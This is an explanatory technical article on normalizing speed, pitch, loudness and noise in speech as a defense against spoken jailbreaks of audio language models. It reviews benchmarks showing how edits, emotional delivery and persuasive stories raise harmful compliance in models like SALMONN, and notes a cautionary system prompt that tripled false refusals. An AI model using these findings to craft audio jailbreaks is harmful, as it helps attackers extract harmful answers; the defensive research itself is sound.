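# Normalizing speech before an audio model hears it, as a defense against spoken jailbreaks

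## What is edited speech, and what would it mean to normalize it?

An audio language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio or Alibaba's open model Qwen2-Audio, takes speech directly as input, without relying on a separate transcript. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a model refuses can depend on how a person speaks as well as on what they say. A model that refuses a request spoken in a flat voice may answer the same request when someone speeds it up, raises its pitch or screams it. Edited speech is a spoken request whose words stay the same while its speed, pitch, loudness, emotion, accent or background sound changes. Normalizing speech means processing it toward a standard form (an even rate, ordinary pitch and loudness, little noise, perhaps a new voice) before the model, or a separate safety check, receives it. The component that does this is called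 a normalizer.

### From sound wave to refusal

A computer stores a recording as a waveform, a list of numbers that track air pressure at regular instants. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 numbers per second (16 kHz), which preserves frequencies up to 8 kHz, enough for intelligible speech. Most models then convert the waveform into a mel-spectrogram. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows, often 25 milliseconds long and starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy at each frequency in each window. It then combines the measurements into bands that are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly like human hearing. The result is a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Edits to the recording are visible in this picture. Speeding up the speech squeezes it along the time axis, shifting the pitch moves the stripes of the voice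 up or down, and adding noise fills the blank areas.

An encoder, a neural network trained on large amounts of audio, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors. A smaller component, the projector, converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model generates an answer from them. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard architecture and notes a trade-off: vectors that keep the fine detail of tone and emotion also give an attacker more to exploit. Older "cascaded" systems transcribe the speech first and pass only the text to the language model. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that transcription discards how the words were spoken, so a scream can affect the language model only by causing transcription errors.

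A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. Training has made declining the likely continuation when the input resembles a harmful request. A screamed request yields different vectors from a calm one, and if the safety training contained few screams, the input may not resemble the harmful requests in that training closely enough to trigger a refusal. This explanation is plausible but unproven. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (Qian and Li, 2026) reports tentative evidence that emotional delivery weakens the internal activity linked to refusal in Qwen2-Audio, but leaves the cause open.

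### Edited speech, optimized noise and persuasive wording

Edited speech is one of three kinds of attack that will reach a normalizer. An attacker can make it with free audio software or a decent actor, without knowing anything about the model.

Optimized noise is a change to the waveform that an attacker computes to make a model produce a chosen output, such as an answer that begins by agreeing to help. The attacker calculates how each number in the waveform should change to make that output more likely, changes them all slightly, and repeats. The resulting clip may sound almost the same as the original to a listener.

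In a persuasive-wording attack, the speaker wraps the request in a story, a role-play or a string of innocent questions. An acoustic normalizer can't stop this kind of attack, because it changes the sound but keeps the words that make the attack work.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar taxonomy. It separates attacks on meaning, speaking style and the signal, and divides signal attacks into optimized perturbations and plain transforms such as pitch shifts. That last distinction matters a great deal for a normalizer, because the obvious way to undo a pitch shift is to shift the pitch back, but a defender can't look up an inverse for an optimized perturbation. The style category also includes translation into another language, which falls outside edited speech because it changes the words.

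### The measures

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Suppose an attack turns each of n requests into an altered version x̃ᵢ, the model M answers it, and a judge E returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Then, in the notation of Feng and colleagues:

attack success rate = (1/n) · Σ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ))

Measured success rates depend on how answers are judged. Cheng and colleagues counted an answer only if it ran past 50 words and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, classified it as harmful. Three volunteers who judged a sample of the same answers got rates up to about 4.5 percentage points higher. Looser criteria, such as counting every answer that isn't a refusal, can mislead far more. In a study of speaker emotion (described below), SALMONN-7B, an open model from 2023, gave no recognizable refusal to 87 percent of the harmful requests,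 but only 28 percent of its answers were harmful.

The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. It should be reported with the attack success rate because any defense can lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind. When Feng and colleagues gave ten open models a cautionary system prompt, the average attack success rate fell from 24.5 to 6.4 percent, while false refusals rose from 17.1 to 46.1 percent.

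Word error rate measures whether the speech remains intelligible. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. If a recognizer transcribes "turn the lights off in the kitchen" as "turn the light off in kitchen", one of the seven words is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 29 percent. A normalizer that garbles speech will also reduce harmful answers, but it is useless as a defense because it keeps the model from recognizing harmless requests too.

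### How much is there to undo?

Jailbreak-AudioBench measures edits one at a time. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,497 explicitly harmful questions and 2,203 implicitly harmful ones, had Google's text-to-speech software read them aloud, and made 20 edited versions of each recording.

| Edit | Strengths | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | volume ×2, ×5, ×10 | amplifies one stretch, typically the first second |
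| Speed | ×0.5, ×1.5 | changes tempo, keeps pitch |
| Tone | −8, −4, +4, +8 semitones | shifts the pitch of the whole recording, keeps duration |
| Intonation | steps of 2, 3 or 4 semitones | raises pitch segment by segment |
| Background noise | crowd, machine, white noise | lays a second sound over the speech |
| Celebrity accent | Kanye West, Donald Trump, Lucy Liu | converts the voice |
| Emotion | laugh, scream | generates the speech with the expression in it |

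A shift of p semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(p/12). Shifting up by eight semitones multiplies frequencies by about 1.59, which raises a male voice from 120 Hz to 190 Hz, and shifting down by eight multiplies them by 0.63. Both changes are large and easy to hear. The paper gives the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 decibels, which literally means the noise is a thousand times as powerful as the speech. It seems more likely that the noise is 30 decibels below the speech, and therefore faint.

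The next table shows each model's attack success rate on the unedited explicit questions and the largest changes, in percentage points, that any single edit caused.

| Model | Unedited | Largest rise | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | +28.6 (machine noise) | −22.9 (speed ×1.5) |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | +21.4 (volume ×10) | −27.6 (intonation, steps of 2) |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | +7.9 (tone +8; West) | −8.1 (scream) |
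| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | +5.6 (intonation, steps of 2) | −0.5 (speed ×1.5) |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | +5.5 (scream) | −2.2 (machine noise) |
| BLSP | 47.5% | +4.0 (laugh) | −13.6 (intonation, steps of 4) |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | +1.5 (speed ×1.5 and two others) | −0.4 (laugh; scream) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | +1.1 (speed ×1.5) | −7.7 (crowd noise) |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | +0.2 (speed ×1.5) | −13.6 (tone +8) |

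The edits affected the two SALMONN models far more than the others. Doubling the volume of a single stretch of speech added 14 points for the 7B version. On the implicit questions, the same models moved less, rising by at most 9.2 points.

Cheng and colleagues report rises below 1.7 points for GPT-4o-Audio, though one result, for machine noise on implicit questions, is exactly 1.7. To save money, they tested this model on only 262 explicit and 237 implicit recordings, so the largest rises amount to about four extra harmful answers. An effect this small is hard to tell from disagreement among judges. The volunteers who rechecked the model's answers to the 262 unedited explicit recordings found three, five and six harmful ones, where Llama Guard 3 had found two.

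Editing speech can also make attacks less successful. On Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits lowered the attack success rate for explicit questions, presumably because the model understood the edited speech less well or answered it more briefly. Normalizing those recordings would, if anything, help the attacker.

Some audio models are robust to edits that change how others respond. Cheng and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of three models with t-SNE, a technique that draws similar vectors close together on a plane. Straight after the encoder, all three models grouped recordings by type of edit, with little regard to meaning. In Qwen2-Audio, the robust model, the recordings were grouped by meaning by layer 8, and the edited recordings lay close to the originals by layer 31. In SALMONN-7B the edits still formed separate clusters at layer 31, and MiniCPM-o-2.6 fell in between. Qwen2-Audio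 may therefore normalize speech internally, though plots of three models can't establish this. Its robustness also has limits. Qian and Li got many more harmful answers from it with panicked or hurried readings of unchanged text. Repeated sampling, in which an attacker tries many edits of one request until one succeeds, is also much more effective than any single edit.

A laugh or a scream is a crude version of emotion, which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied more closely in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They synthesized 520 harmful requests in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness) at three intensities each, for a total of 8,320 recordings. They used the same words and speaker for every version of a request, and kept a recording only when at least three annotators agreed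 on the emotion and its strength. GPT-4o then judged ten models' answers to the recordings.

The differences were mostly modest. MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave harmful answers to 3.3 percent of neutral requests and 8.0 percent of angry ones, rising to 16.9 percent at the highest intensity of anger. SALMONN-13B's rate rose from 72.9 percent for neutral requests to 81.0 percent for disgusted ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 3.1 to 4.8 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni stayed below 0.4 percent throughout. No single emotion was the worst for every model, so a defense that detects only anger would not protect them all. Feng and colleagues also conclude that most models are most vulnerable at medium intensity, but their figures show that pattern in only five of the ten models.

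For SALMONN-7B and SpeechGPT, the neutral voice drew more harmful answers than any of the five emotions. Normalizing an angry request to a neutral voice would therefore make these two models less safe.

A control experiment suggests a still smaller effect in stronger models. In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) mainly study persuasive stories read in persuasive voices. To test the voice alone, they removed the stories and had a speech synthesizer read plainly harmful requests in a commanding tone. The attack success rate stayed below 10 percent. GPT-4o answered 5 percent of the requests as text and 6 percent as speech, whether the voice was plain or commanding. The paper makes the same claim for all the models it evaluated, but gives figures only for GPT-4o.

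In a related comparison, an urgent tone raised the rate from 1.0 to 1.6 percent on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3 to 5.6 percent on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Yu and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 30 percent and as proof that delivery alone can serve as an attack. On the test set's 300 requests, the increases amount to roughly two extra answers from GPT-4o Realtime and four from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is weak evidence for so broad a claim.

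Their stories had a much larger effect. When a nested fictional narrative surrounded the request, GPT-4o Realtime complied 44 percent of the time in text, about 48 percent in a neutral voice, and 58 percent in the most effective of five vocal styles. A perfect normalizer would only reduce compliance from 58 to about 48 percent. It would help even less on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the story succeeded 84 to 89 percent of the time in writing and in every voice.

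All of these models date from 2023 to 2025, and the effects are strongest in the oldest and weakest of them. The case for normalization therefore rests mainly on open models with poor safety training and on attackers who combine or repeat edits.

### The defense as a function

Let x be a neutral recording of a request and e an edit, so that an undefended model M receives e(x). The defense places a function N in front of the model, which then answers N(e(x)). The hope is that

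N(e(x)) ≈ N(x)

for every edit an attacker is likely to use. If the two normalized recordings are close enough, the model should treat them alike and refuse the edited request whenever it refuses the neutral one. "Close" has to mean close for the encoder. Two clips can sound the same to a person and still produce very different vectors, which is exactly what optimized noise exploits.

N can satisfy the formula without recovering the original recording, for example by consistently giving every speaker the same synthetic voice. But a normalizer that outputs only silence also satisfies it perfectly, so the formula is not enough on its own. N must also preserve the words, as measured by word error rate, and leave the model as willing as before to answer harmless requests, as measured by the false refusal rate.

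Even then, N can only reduce the attack success rate to the model's rate on N(x). On explicit questions, the rate for neutral recordings is below 1 percent for GPT-4o-Audio but 31 percent for SALMONN-7B, so undoing every edit would still leave SALMONN-7B answering nearly a third of those requests. The model may also respond differently to N(x) than to x, because processing leaves traces in the audio, and a model that changes its answers when one second of speech gets louder may well react to those traces too. Any test of a normalizer therefore has to run the neutral recordings through it as well as the edited ones.

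## How are speed, pitch and loudness corrected?

A normalizer that keeps the speaker's own voice can adjust its speed, pitch and loudness. The software measures each of these in the incoming recording and changes it to match a target value. Engineers have had good tools for making these changes for decades, mostly from music production and telephony. Measuring the three properties is less reliable than changing them, and the software has no record of how the speech sounded before someone edited it.

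### Changing the sample rate

Recordings reach a speech system at many sample rates. A traditional phone call carries 8,000 samples per second, and a laptop microphone usually delivers 44,100 or 48,000. Most audio language models take 16,000, so the normalizer starts by converting each recording to the same rate.

A recording with f samples per second can represent only frequencies up to f/2. If software converts 48 kHz audio to 16 kHz by keeping every third sample, the limit drops to 8 kHz, and sound above it folds back into the range below, an effect called aliasing. Hiss at 10 kHz, which is common in an "s", turns up as a false component at 16 − 10 = 6 kHz. To prevent this, the converter first applies an anti-alias filter, which removes everything above 8 kHz, and then drops samples. Converting the file back to 48 kHz can't restore the top of the "s", because it adds samples between the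 existing ones but leaves the range above 8 kHz empty.

A proper sample-rate conversion changes the number of samples and the playback rate together, so the speech keeps its speed and pitch. Changing only the playback rate alters both. At 16 kHz, a 120 Hz voice repeats its waveform about every 133 samples. If a device plays those samples 1.5 times as fast, each repetition takes 1/180 of a second instead of 1/120. The sentence ends in two-thirds of the time, and the pitch rises seven semitones to 180 Hz. The formants, the resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another, rise by the same ratio, which is why sped-up tape sounds like a cartoon chipmunk. Ellis (2013), in *Time & Pitch Scaling*, a lecture at Columbia University, writes a change of time scale as x(t/r) and asks why one shouldn't just change the sampling rate; the reason is that this also shifts the pitch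 and formants.

Cheng and colleagues write their speed edit as x′(t) = x(β·t), where β is the speed factor. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second attack benchmark that reuses the same speed, pitch and volume strengths, gives the same formula. Read literally, the formula changes the pitch along with the speed, yet both papers say that the pitch stays fixed. The command that Cheng and colleagues give, the tempo function of the free audio program SoX, does keep the pitch fixed. A defender needs to know which method an attacker used, because slower playback completely undoes a plain speed-up but would lower the pitch of a recording sped up with SoX's tempo function.

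### Stretching speech without changing its pitch

Driedger and Müller (2014), in *TSM Toolbox*, describe time-scale modification as stretching or compressing a recording without altering its pitch. The normalizer chooses the amount from the speaking rate:

stretch factor α = measured rate / target rate

If someone speaks at six syllables per second and the target is four, the stretch factor α is 1.5, so a ten-second request becomes fifteen seconds long, which also adds delay. Software can estimate the speaking rate by counting syllables from the rises and falls in loudness or by using word timings from a speech recognizer. The estimate is less reliable for short requests, because missing one syllable in an eight-syllable command changes it by an eighth. Long pauses also make the estimate too low unless the software excludes them.

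Software usually stretches speech by overlap-add. It cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, perhaps 25 milliseconds long, and fades each one in and out. It then spaces the frames differently in the output. For α = 1.5, it might take a frame every 8 milliseconds from the input and place one every 12 milliseconds in the output. Each frame still plays at its original speed, so its pitch doesn't change.

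Plain overlap-add produces rough speech because a peak in one frame can land on a trough in the next and partly cancel it. Waveform matching fixes this by searching a few milliseconds either side of each frame's planned position for the piece of input that best continues the waveform already written. The search has to span about one pitch period (8.3 milliseconds for a 120 Hz voice) to be sure of finding a good match. SoX's tempo function uses this method, known as WSOLA, so an attacker may well change the speed of speech with the same code that a defender uses to change it back.

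Even then, speeding speech up and slowing it down again doesn't restore the original exactly. Speeding it up discards short stretches of waveform, and slowing it down fills the time with near-copies of what remains. This does little harm to a steady vowel, but a "t" or a "k" lasts only a few hundredths of a second, and the software can blur it, skip it or play it twice.

The phase vocoder works on frequencies instead. It measures the spectrum in overlapping windows and records, for each frequency, both its strength and its phase, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle. The change in phase from one window to the next gives the exact frequency ω of each component. The software then spaces the windows H seconds apart in the output and advances every phase accordingly:

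new phase = previous phase + ω · H

Each component now continues smoothly from window to window, but the components drift relative to one another. This drift harms speech because many frequencies line up at each pulse from the vocal folds. When they no longer line up, the voice sounds distant and slightly echoing. Laroche and Dolson (1997), in *Phase-Vocoder*, call this artifact "phasiness". They note that the method has a good reputation mainly for large changes to music with several notes at once, or to sounds with no pitch. For a single voice, overlap-add with waveform matching is usually better, and it needs less computation.

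### Measuring pitch

The pitch of a voice follows its fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Aalto University's *Fundamental frequency (F0)*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives a typical range of roughly 80 to 450 Hz and notes that the value changes constantly within a sentence. Software estimates it by finding the delay at which a short piece of waveform best matches a shifted copy of itself. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, a 120 Hz voice should match after about 133 samples.

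The classic measure of that match is autocorrelation, which multiplies each sample by the one τ samples later and adds up the products. The match is also strong when τ is two periods, three periods and so on, so the software can easily choose the wrong delay. If it picks two periods, it reports half the true pitch, a mistake known as an octave error.

de Cheveigné and Kawahara (2002), in *YIN, a fundamental frequency estimator for speech and music*, reduced these errors through a series of changes that many pitch trackers still use. They replaced the products with squared differences:

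d(τ) = Σ (xⱼ − xⱼ₊τ)²

For a perfectly periodic sound, d is zero when τ equals the period. When speech is getting louder, products are inflated at long delays, which makes the pitch estimate too low. Squared differences avoid this bias. YIN then divides d(τ) by its average over all delays up to τ, which prevents it from choosing very short delays, and picks the shortest delay at which the result dips below a threshold of 0.1. Taking the shortest such delay helps YIN avoid choosing two periods instead of one.

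| Step added | Gross errors |
|---|---|
| Autocorrelation alone | 10.0% |
| Squared differences | 1.95% |
| Division by the running average | 1.69% |
| Shortest delay below the threshold | 0.78% |
| Interpolation between samples | 0.77% |
| Best estimate from the surrounding moments | 0.50% |

A gross error here is a pitch estimate more than 20 percent away from a reference measured with electrodes placed across the speaker's larynx. These figures come from a small set of recordings chosen to illustrate the method. On a larger set, de Cheveigné and Kawahara report about a third as many errors as the best competing methods. They reasonably excluded creaky and otherwise irregular stretches of voice from the statistics, because such stretches have no clear correct pitch. A normalizer can't skip these stretches, because they are common in screams and in hoarse or panicked speech, which are among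 the deliveries it is meant to correct.

The Aalto University chapter shows how weaker methods of estimating pitch perform. On a sample of clean speech, taking the strongest peak in the spectrum produced octave errors in about one voiced frame in ten. Autocorrelation differed from a refined version of YIN by 85 cents on average, where a cent is a hundredth of a semitone. A neural estimator that judged every frame separately differed by about 200 cents, and smoothing its output over seven frames reduced this only to about 160. The chapter attributes this to the missing continuity between frames, since pitch rarely jumps an octave in a hundredth of a second. These averages measure agreement with another estimate, so they don't establish which method was most accurate. The chapter also warns that background noise and competing speakers make the task harder.

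A normalizer that applies one pitch shift to a whole request is less sensitive to pitch-tracking errors because it can use the median pitch over all voiced frames, which a few octave errors hardly change. The correction fails when most of the frames are wrong. If the tracker reads a 120 Hz voice as 60 Hz and the target is 120 Hz, the normalizer will raise an ordinary voice by an octave.

### Shifting pitch

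Because a shift of s semitones multiplies the pitch by 2^(s/12), the normalizer finds its correction by solving for s:

s = 12 · log₂(target pitch / measured pitch)

The simplest way to apply the shift combines the two tools already described. To raise a voice by four semitones, a ratio of 1.26, the software stretches the recording to 1.26 times its length and then plays it 1.26 times as fast. This restores the original duration and raises every frequency by 26 percent, including the formants. A resonance at 500 Hz moves to 630 Hz, so the speaker sounds smaller as well as higher-pitched. SoX's pitch command, which Cheng and colleagues used for their uniform shifts, works this way.

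Pitch-synchronous overlap-add changes the pitch of a voice but leaves its formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, roughly where they were. The software marks each pulse of the vocal folds and cuts out a piece of the recording about two periods long around it. It sets the pieces closer together to raise the pitch or further apart to lower it, and repeats or drops some of them to keep the duration the same. The formants barely move because the shape of each piece doesn't change. Errors in pitch tracking misplace the pulse marks and become audible. Very large shifts sound unnatural because the pieces overlap too much or leave gaps.

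A source-filter vocoder such as WORLD separates speech into a pitch contour, a smooth spectral envelope that carries the formants, and a measure of how noisy the voice is in each frequency band, all of which vary over time. The software can change the pitch contour freely, even flatten it into a monotone, and then generate a new waveform. This flexibility also creates more ways to fail. For example, if the analysis misclassifies a breathy consonant as voiced, the new waveform buzzes at that point.

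If the normalizer shifts pitch by a different method than the attacker used, it leaves part of the attacker's change in place. Suppose an attacker uses SoX to raise a voice's pitch and formants together, and the normalizer uses pitch-synchronous overlap-add, which lowers the pitch but not the formants. The pitch returns to 120 Hz, but the formants stay 26 percent too high. The model then receives a low voice with the resonances of a much smaller person, which matches neither the original recording nor the attacker's version.

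### Setting the loudness

Software could measure loudness by the highest peak in a recording, but one cough would then set the volume for the whole request. Broadcasters use a measure closer to human hearing, expressed in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale). The meter filters the audio to reflect the ear's greater sensitivity to higher frequencies and computes the average squared value z in overlapping blocks of 400 milliseconds. For a single channel, the loudness of a block is

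L = −0.691 + 10 · log₁₀(z)

The meter discards blocks below −70 LUFS as silence. It then averages the rest, discards any block more than 10 units below that average, and averages again. To reach a target, the normalizer multiplies every sample by

gain = 10^((target − measured)/20)

A recording at −33 LUFS needs its amplitude multiplied by 3.16 to reach −23 LUFS, the level European broadcasters use. Loudness correction takes the least computation of the corrections and is the safest. Turning a whole recording up or down doesn't change its pitch or timing, so a badly chosen target does little harm as long as the result doesn't clip.

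But a single gain can't undo the volume edit in the benchmarks, which amplifies only one part of the request (the first verb, in the version Peng and colleagues use). If a four-second request is spoken evenly at −23 LUFS, amplifying its first second tenfold adds 20 decibels to that second. This raises the average so much that the meter discards most of the other three seconds as too quiet. The meter reads about −4 LUFS, so the normalizer turns everything down by about 19 decibels. The first second ends up near its original level, while the rest becomes faint, still 20 decibels quieter than the first second.

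A compressor, which adjusts the gain from moment to moment, would reduce the difference between loud and quiet passages. It would also raise the background noise in pauses and weaken the stress that speakers put on important words.

### The problem of the unknown original

Suppose an attacker raises a 120 Hz voice by four semitones, to 120 × 1.26 = 151 Hz. Anyone who knows about the shift can lower the recording by four semitones and recover the original almost exactly. A normalizer with a target of 120 Hz also makes the right correction in this case, because it measures 151 Hz and lowers the recording by 4.0 semitones.

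It succeeds only because the speaker's natural pitch happened to equal the target. When a person whose voice naturally sits at 200 Hz makes an unedited request, the same normalizer computes

12 · log₂(120/200) = −8.8 semitones

and lowers the voice by that amount. The largest uniform pitch shift in Jailbreak-AudioBench is eight semitones, so the defense has altered an innocent recording more than that attack would. (The benchmark's stepped intonation edit goes further, but only for part of the sentence.)

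The effect of lowering pitch depends on the model. When Cheng and colleagues lowered the pitch of explicit harmful requests by eight semitones, the attack success rate rose by 11.5 percentage points on SALMONN-13B and by 3.0 points on VITA-1.5. It fell by 5.1 points on Qwen2-Audio and didn't change on GPT-4o-Audio. These results don't predict the effect of a particular normalizer, because the researchers edited a synthetic voice with one program. But they indicate that shifting every voice to 120 Hz could make SALMONN-13B less safe for speakers with higher voices, even when no one is attacking it.

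Better pitch tracking won't recover a speaker's natural pitch, because the pitch of the recording depends on both the natural pitch and the size of any edit, and the normalizer has neither. A voice at 151 Hz could be a 120 Hz speaker raised by four semitones, a 190 Hz speaker lowered by four, or an unedited speaker. Formants offer a clue because they tend to vary with body size, but a SoX shift moves them along with the pitch, so the result is a fairly plausible voice for a larger or smaller person. A personal device could use its owner's usual pitch as the target, but that helps little when the owner is the attacker or when the attacker uses a synthetic voice that the device has never processed.

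The normalizer therefore maps speech to a value typical of some population, and its designer has to decide how strictly to apply this mapping. A lenient version would correct only voices outside the normal range. With Aalto University's limits of 80 and 450 Hz, it would leave the 200 Hz speaker unchanged but let most of the attacks through. Of the benchmark's four uniform shifts, only the largest downward one would move a 120 Hz voice outside those limits, to 76 Hz. None of the four would move a 200 Hz voice out of range.

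A strict version shifts every voice to the same pitch. It gives the 120 Hz speaker and the attacker's 151 Hz copy the same pitch, as the defense requires, but it also alters nearly every honest user's voice. In a real product, the gentle version would probably annoy fewer people and stop fewer attacks. The strict version makes sense only if the model handles large pitch shifts well, and such a model has less need for pitch correction.

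Correcting speed raises the same difficulty. Some people naturally speak at six syllables per second, and a target of four would slow them to two-thirds of their normal pace. Cheng and colleagues found that slowing speech to half speed raised the attack success rate on SALMONN-13B by 16.8 points, while speeding it up lowered the rate sharply. For that model, slowing down fast talkers seems to change speed in the wrong direction.

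### Which edits a normalizer can reverse

A uniform change of speed, pitch or gain is easy to reverse because it can be described by one number and leaves almost all of the original speech intact. A defender who knows that number, or estimates it accurately, can apply the opposite change and recover the speech, apart from small processing artifacts.

Clipping occurs when amplification pushes samples past the largest value a file can hold, so the software stores the maximum instead. This destroys information because many different waveforms produce the same flattened peaks. Turning the volume down afterwards makes the flattened peaks smaller but does not restore their shape. A tenfold amplification will clip speech recorded at a normal level unless the file format leaves room for larger values. Restoration software can only estimate plausible replacements for the lost peaks.

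The stepped intonation edit falls between these cases. With steps of four semitones, it raises successive equal-length segments by 0, 4, 8 and 12 semitones. A defender who knew the boundaries and the steps could lower each segment by the right amount. A normalizer that applies a single shift will remove roughly the average, six semitones, and leave the segments at −6, −2, +2 and +6 semitones from their original pitch. It could instead flatten the whole pitch contour with a vocoder, but that would also remove pitch changes that carry meaning in honest speech. In English, a rising pitch can be the only difference between "you locked the door?" and "you locked the door".

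Emotion and accent can't be reversed this way. A scream is higher and louder than calm speech, but it also has a harsher tone, longer vowels and irregular vibration, so it still sounds like a scream at a lower pitch and volume. The laughing and screaming versions in Jailbreak-AudioBench also have no calm original to recover, because Cheng and colleagues generated them directly from the text with a speech model called Dia. An accent changes which vowels and consonants a person produces, and adjusting speed, pitch or volume can't turn one vowel into another. To remove emotion or accent, a normalizer has to replace the recording with the same words spoken in a new voice.

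## How do noise suppression and re-synthesis work, and what do they remove?

Some normalizers change more than a recording's speed, pitch and loudness. The lightest reduce background hiss, and the heaviest discard the recording and have a synthetic voice read the words again. Engineers developed nearly all of these methods to clean up phone calls, save bandwidth or stop optimized noise. None of those purposes requires changing how a person speaks, so a method can work as intended and still pass a scream to the model.

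### Turning down the noise

Spectral subtraction, which dates from the 1970s, estimates the background noise while nobody is speaking. The software measures the average noise power |N|² at each frequency during the pauses, then subtracts it from the power |Y|² of the noisy speech in each short window:

speech power ≈ max(|Y|² − |N|², 0)

Spectral subtraction removes an estimate of the average noise spectrum from the noisy recording, keeps the recording's phase, and converts the result back into a waveform. Real noise fluctuates around its average, so the subtraction leaves isolated peaks, which listeners hear as brief random tones.

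A Wiener filter multiplies instead of subtracting. If R is the ratio of speech power to noise power at one frequency and moment, the filter applies the gain

G = R / (1 + R)

The gain is 0.9 where speech is nine times as powerful as the noise, so the sound passes almost unchanged. It falls to 0.09 where the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

Both methods depend on a good noise estimate. Of the three backgrounds in Jailbreak-AudioBench, white noise is the easiest to estimate because it is steady. Crowd noise is the hardest because it changes constantly and consists of speech. Newer suppressors use a neural network to choose the gains. RNNoise, a small open program, sets the gain for 22 frequency bands a hundred times a second. DeepFilterNet does something similar, then combines neighboring windows at lower frequencies to recover more of the voice's regular structure. Developers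 train these networks to recover clean speech that has been mixed with recorded noise.

A gain makes a sound louder or quieter, but it can't move energy from one frequency or moment to another. If an attacker raises a 120 Hz voice to 151 Hz, the voice still has energy at 151, 302 and 453 Hz after suppression. The speaking rate doesn't change either. Training reinforces this limit, because the network learns to recover a clean recording with the same delivery as the noisy one. A scream is rough and somewhat noise-like, so a network that has rarely processed one may suppress parts of it, but this would also damage the words.

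Suppressors are also poorly suited to optimized noise, which is usually too faint for them to remove. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that attacks on voice-based identity checks often leave the speech more than 30 decibels above the perturbation, which makes it more than a thousand times as powerful. At 30 decibels, even a Wiener filter with a perfect noise estimate multiplies the signal by 1000/1001, or about 0.999. The filter removes more in the quiet gaps between sounds, but it leaves the perturbation almost untouched wherever the speech is loud.

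### Adding noise on purpose

Noise flooding takes the opposite approach and adds random noise z to the recording:

y = x + σ·z

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. A control test in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) helps explain why adding noise can work. The test let each audio sample change by at most a thousandth of full scale. Random changes of that size left the word error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, at about 5 percent, the same as for clean speech. Optimized changes within the same limit raised it to 38 percent. The damage came from the exact pattern of the changes and had little to do with their size. Flooding the audio with noise doesn't remove that pattern, but it makes the model respond to the pattern plus random noise, which the attacker didn't optimize for.

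Qian and Li's small comparison of defenses included a version of noise flooding with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, which means the noise has a hundredth of the power of the speech. That is enough to cover a faint perturbation but far too little to hide the raised pitch or hurried pace of a panicked voice.

### Lossy compression

To save space, MP3 and AAC encoders split sound into frequency components, estimate which ones are inaudible next to louder neighbors, and store those coarsely or not at all. Opus, common in internet calls, combines a coder of this kind with a speech coder that uses linear prediction, which approximates each sample as a weighted sum of the samples before it. The weights describe the resonances of the speaker's vocal tract.

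Compression may destroy optimized noise because attackers often hide it where people can't hear it, and compression removes detail from those same regions. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes one attack that places its changes beneath louder sounds, where an MP3 encoder does most of its data reduction. But an encoder that models human hearing should preserve features of delivery such as a scream or a change of pace, because people notice them immediately.

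Hussain and colleagues also tested a more drastic method that reduces speech to its linear-prediction weights or its mel-spectrogram and builds a new waveform from the result. A mel-spectrogram contains no phase, so the software has to estimate a new one, and much of the fine waveform detail is lost. The mel-spectrogram does keep the rhythm and pitch of the voice, so they return in the new waveform.

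WaveGuard uses these transformations to detect attacks. It transcribes the recording before and after processing and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much, on the theory that processing disrupts optimized noise more than ordinary speech. A request that is merely sped up or shouted should produce much the same transcript both times, so this detector would probably miss it.

### Diffusion purification

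A diffusion model is a generative network trained to remove noise step by step. Its developers add noise to recordings in many small steps until only noise remains, and train the network to reverse each step. If it starts from pure noise, the network generates new speech.

For defense, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, start partway. Their system, AudioPure, mixes the incoming recording x with random noise z, up to step n of the noising process:

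xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

Here ᾱₙ is the fraction of the original signal's power that remains after n steps. The network then runs the same number of steps in reverse. The added noise masks the perturbation, and the network replaces the noise with sound typical of the clean speech it was trained on. By default, AudioPure uses three of the 200 steps in the full process.

The number of steps has to match the strength of the attack. Wu and colleagues tested a classifier that recognizes single spoken digits. Against a faint perturbation, its accuracy was 94 percent after one step but only 67 percent after ten, because the added noise had begun to erase the digit. Against a perturbation eight times as large, accuracy was zero after one step and 69 percent after five.

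Several later systems refine this design. Bai and colleagues ran AudioPure on attacked recordings with and without its denoising stage, and found that the added noise alone gave most of the protection. They therefore trained a network to choose noise that disrupts the attack but preserves the speaker's identity, and made denoising an optional step to improve sound quality. This suggests that much of the benefit of diffusion purification comes from a form of noise flooding, although they tested speaker verification, not an audio language model.

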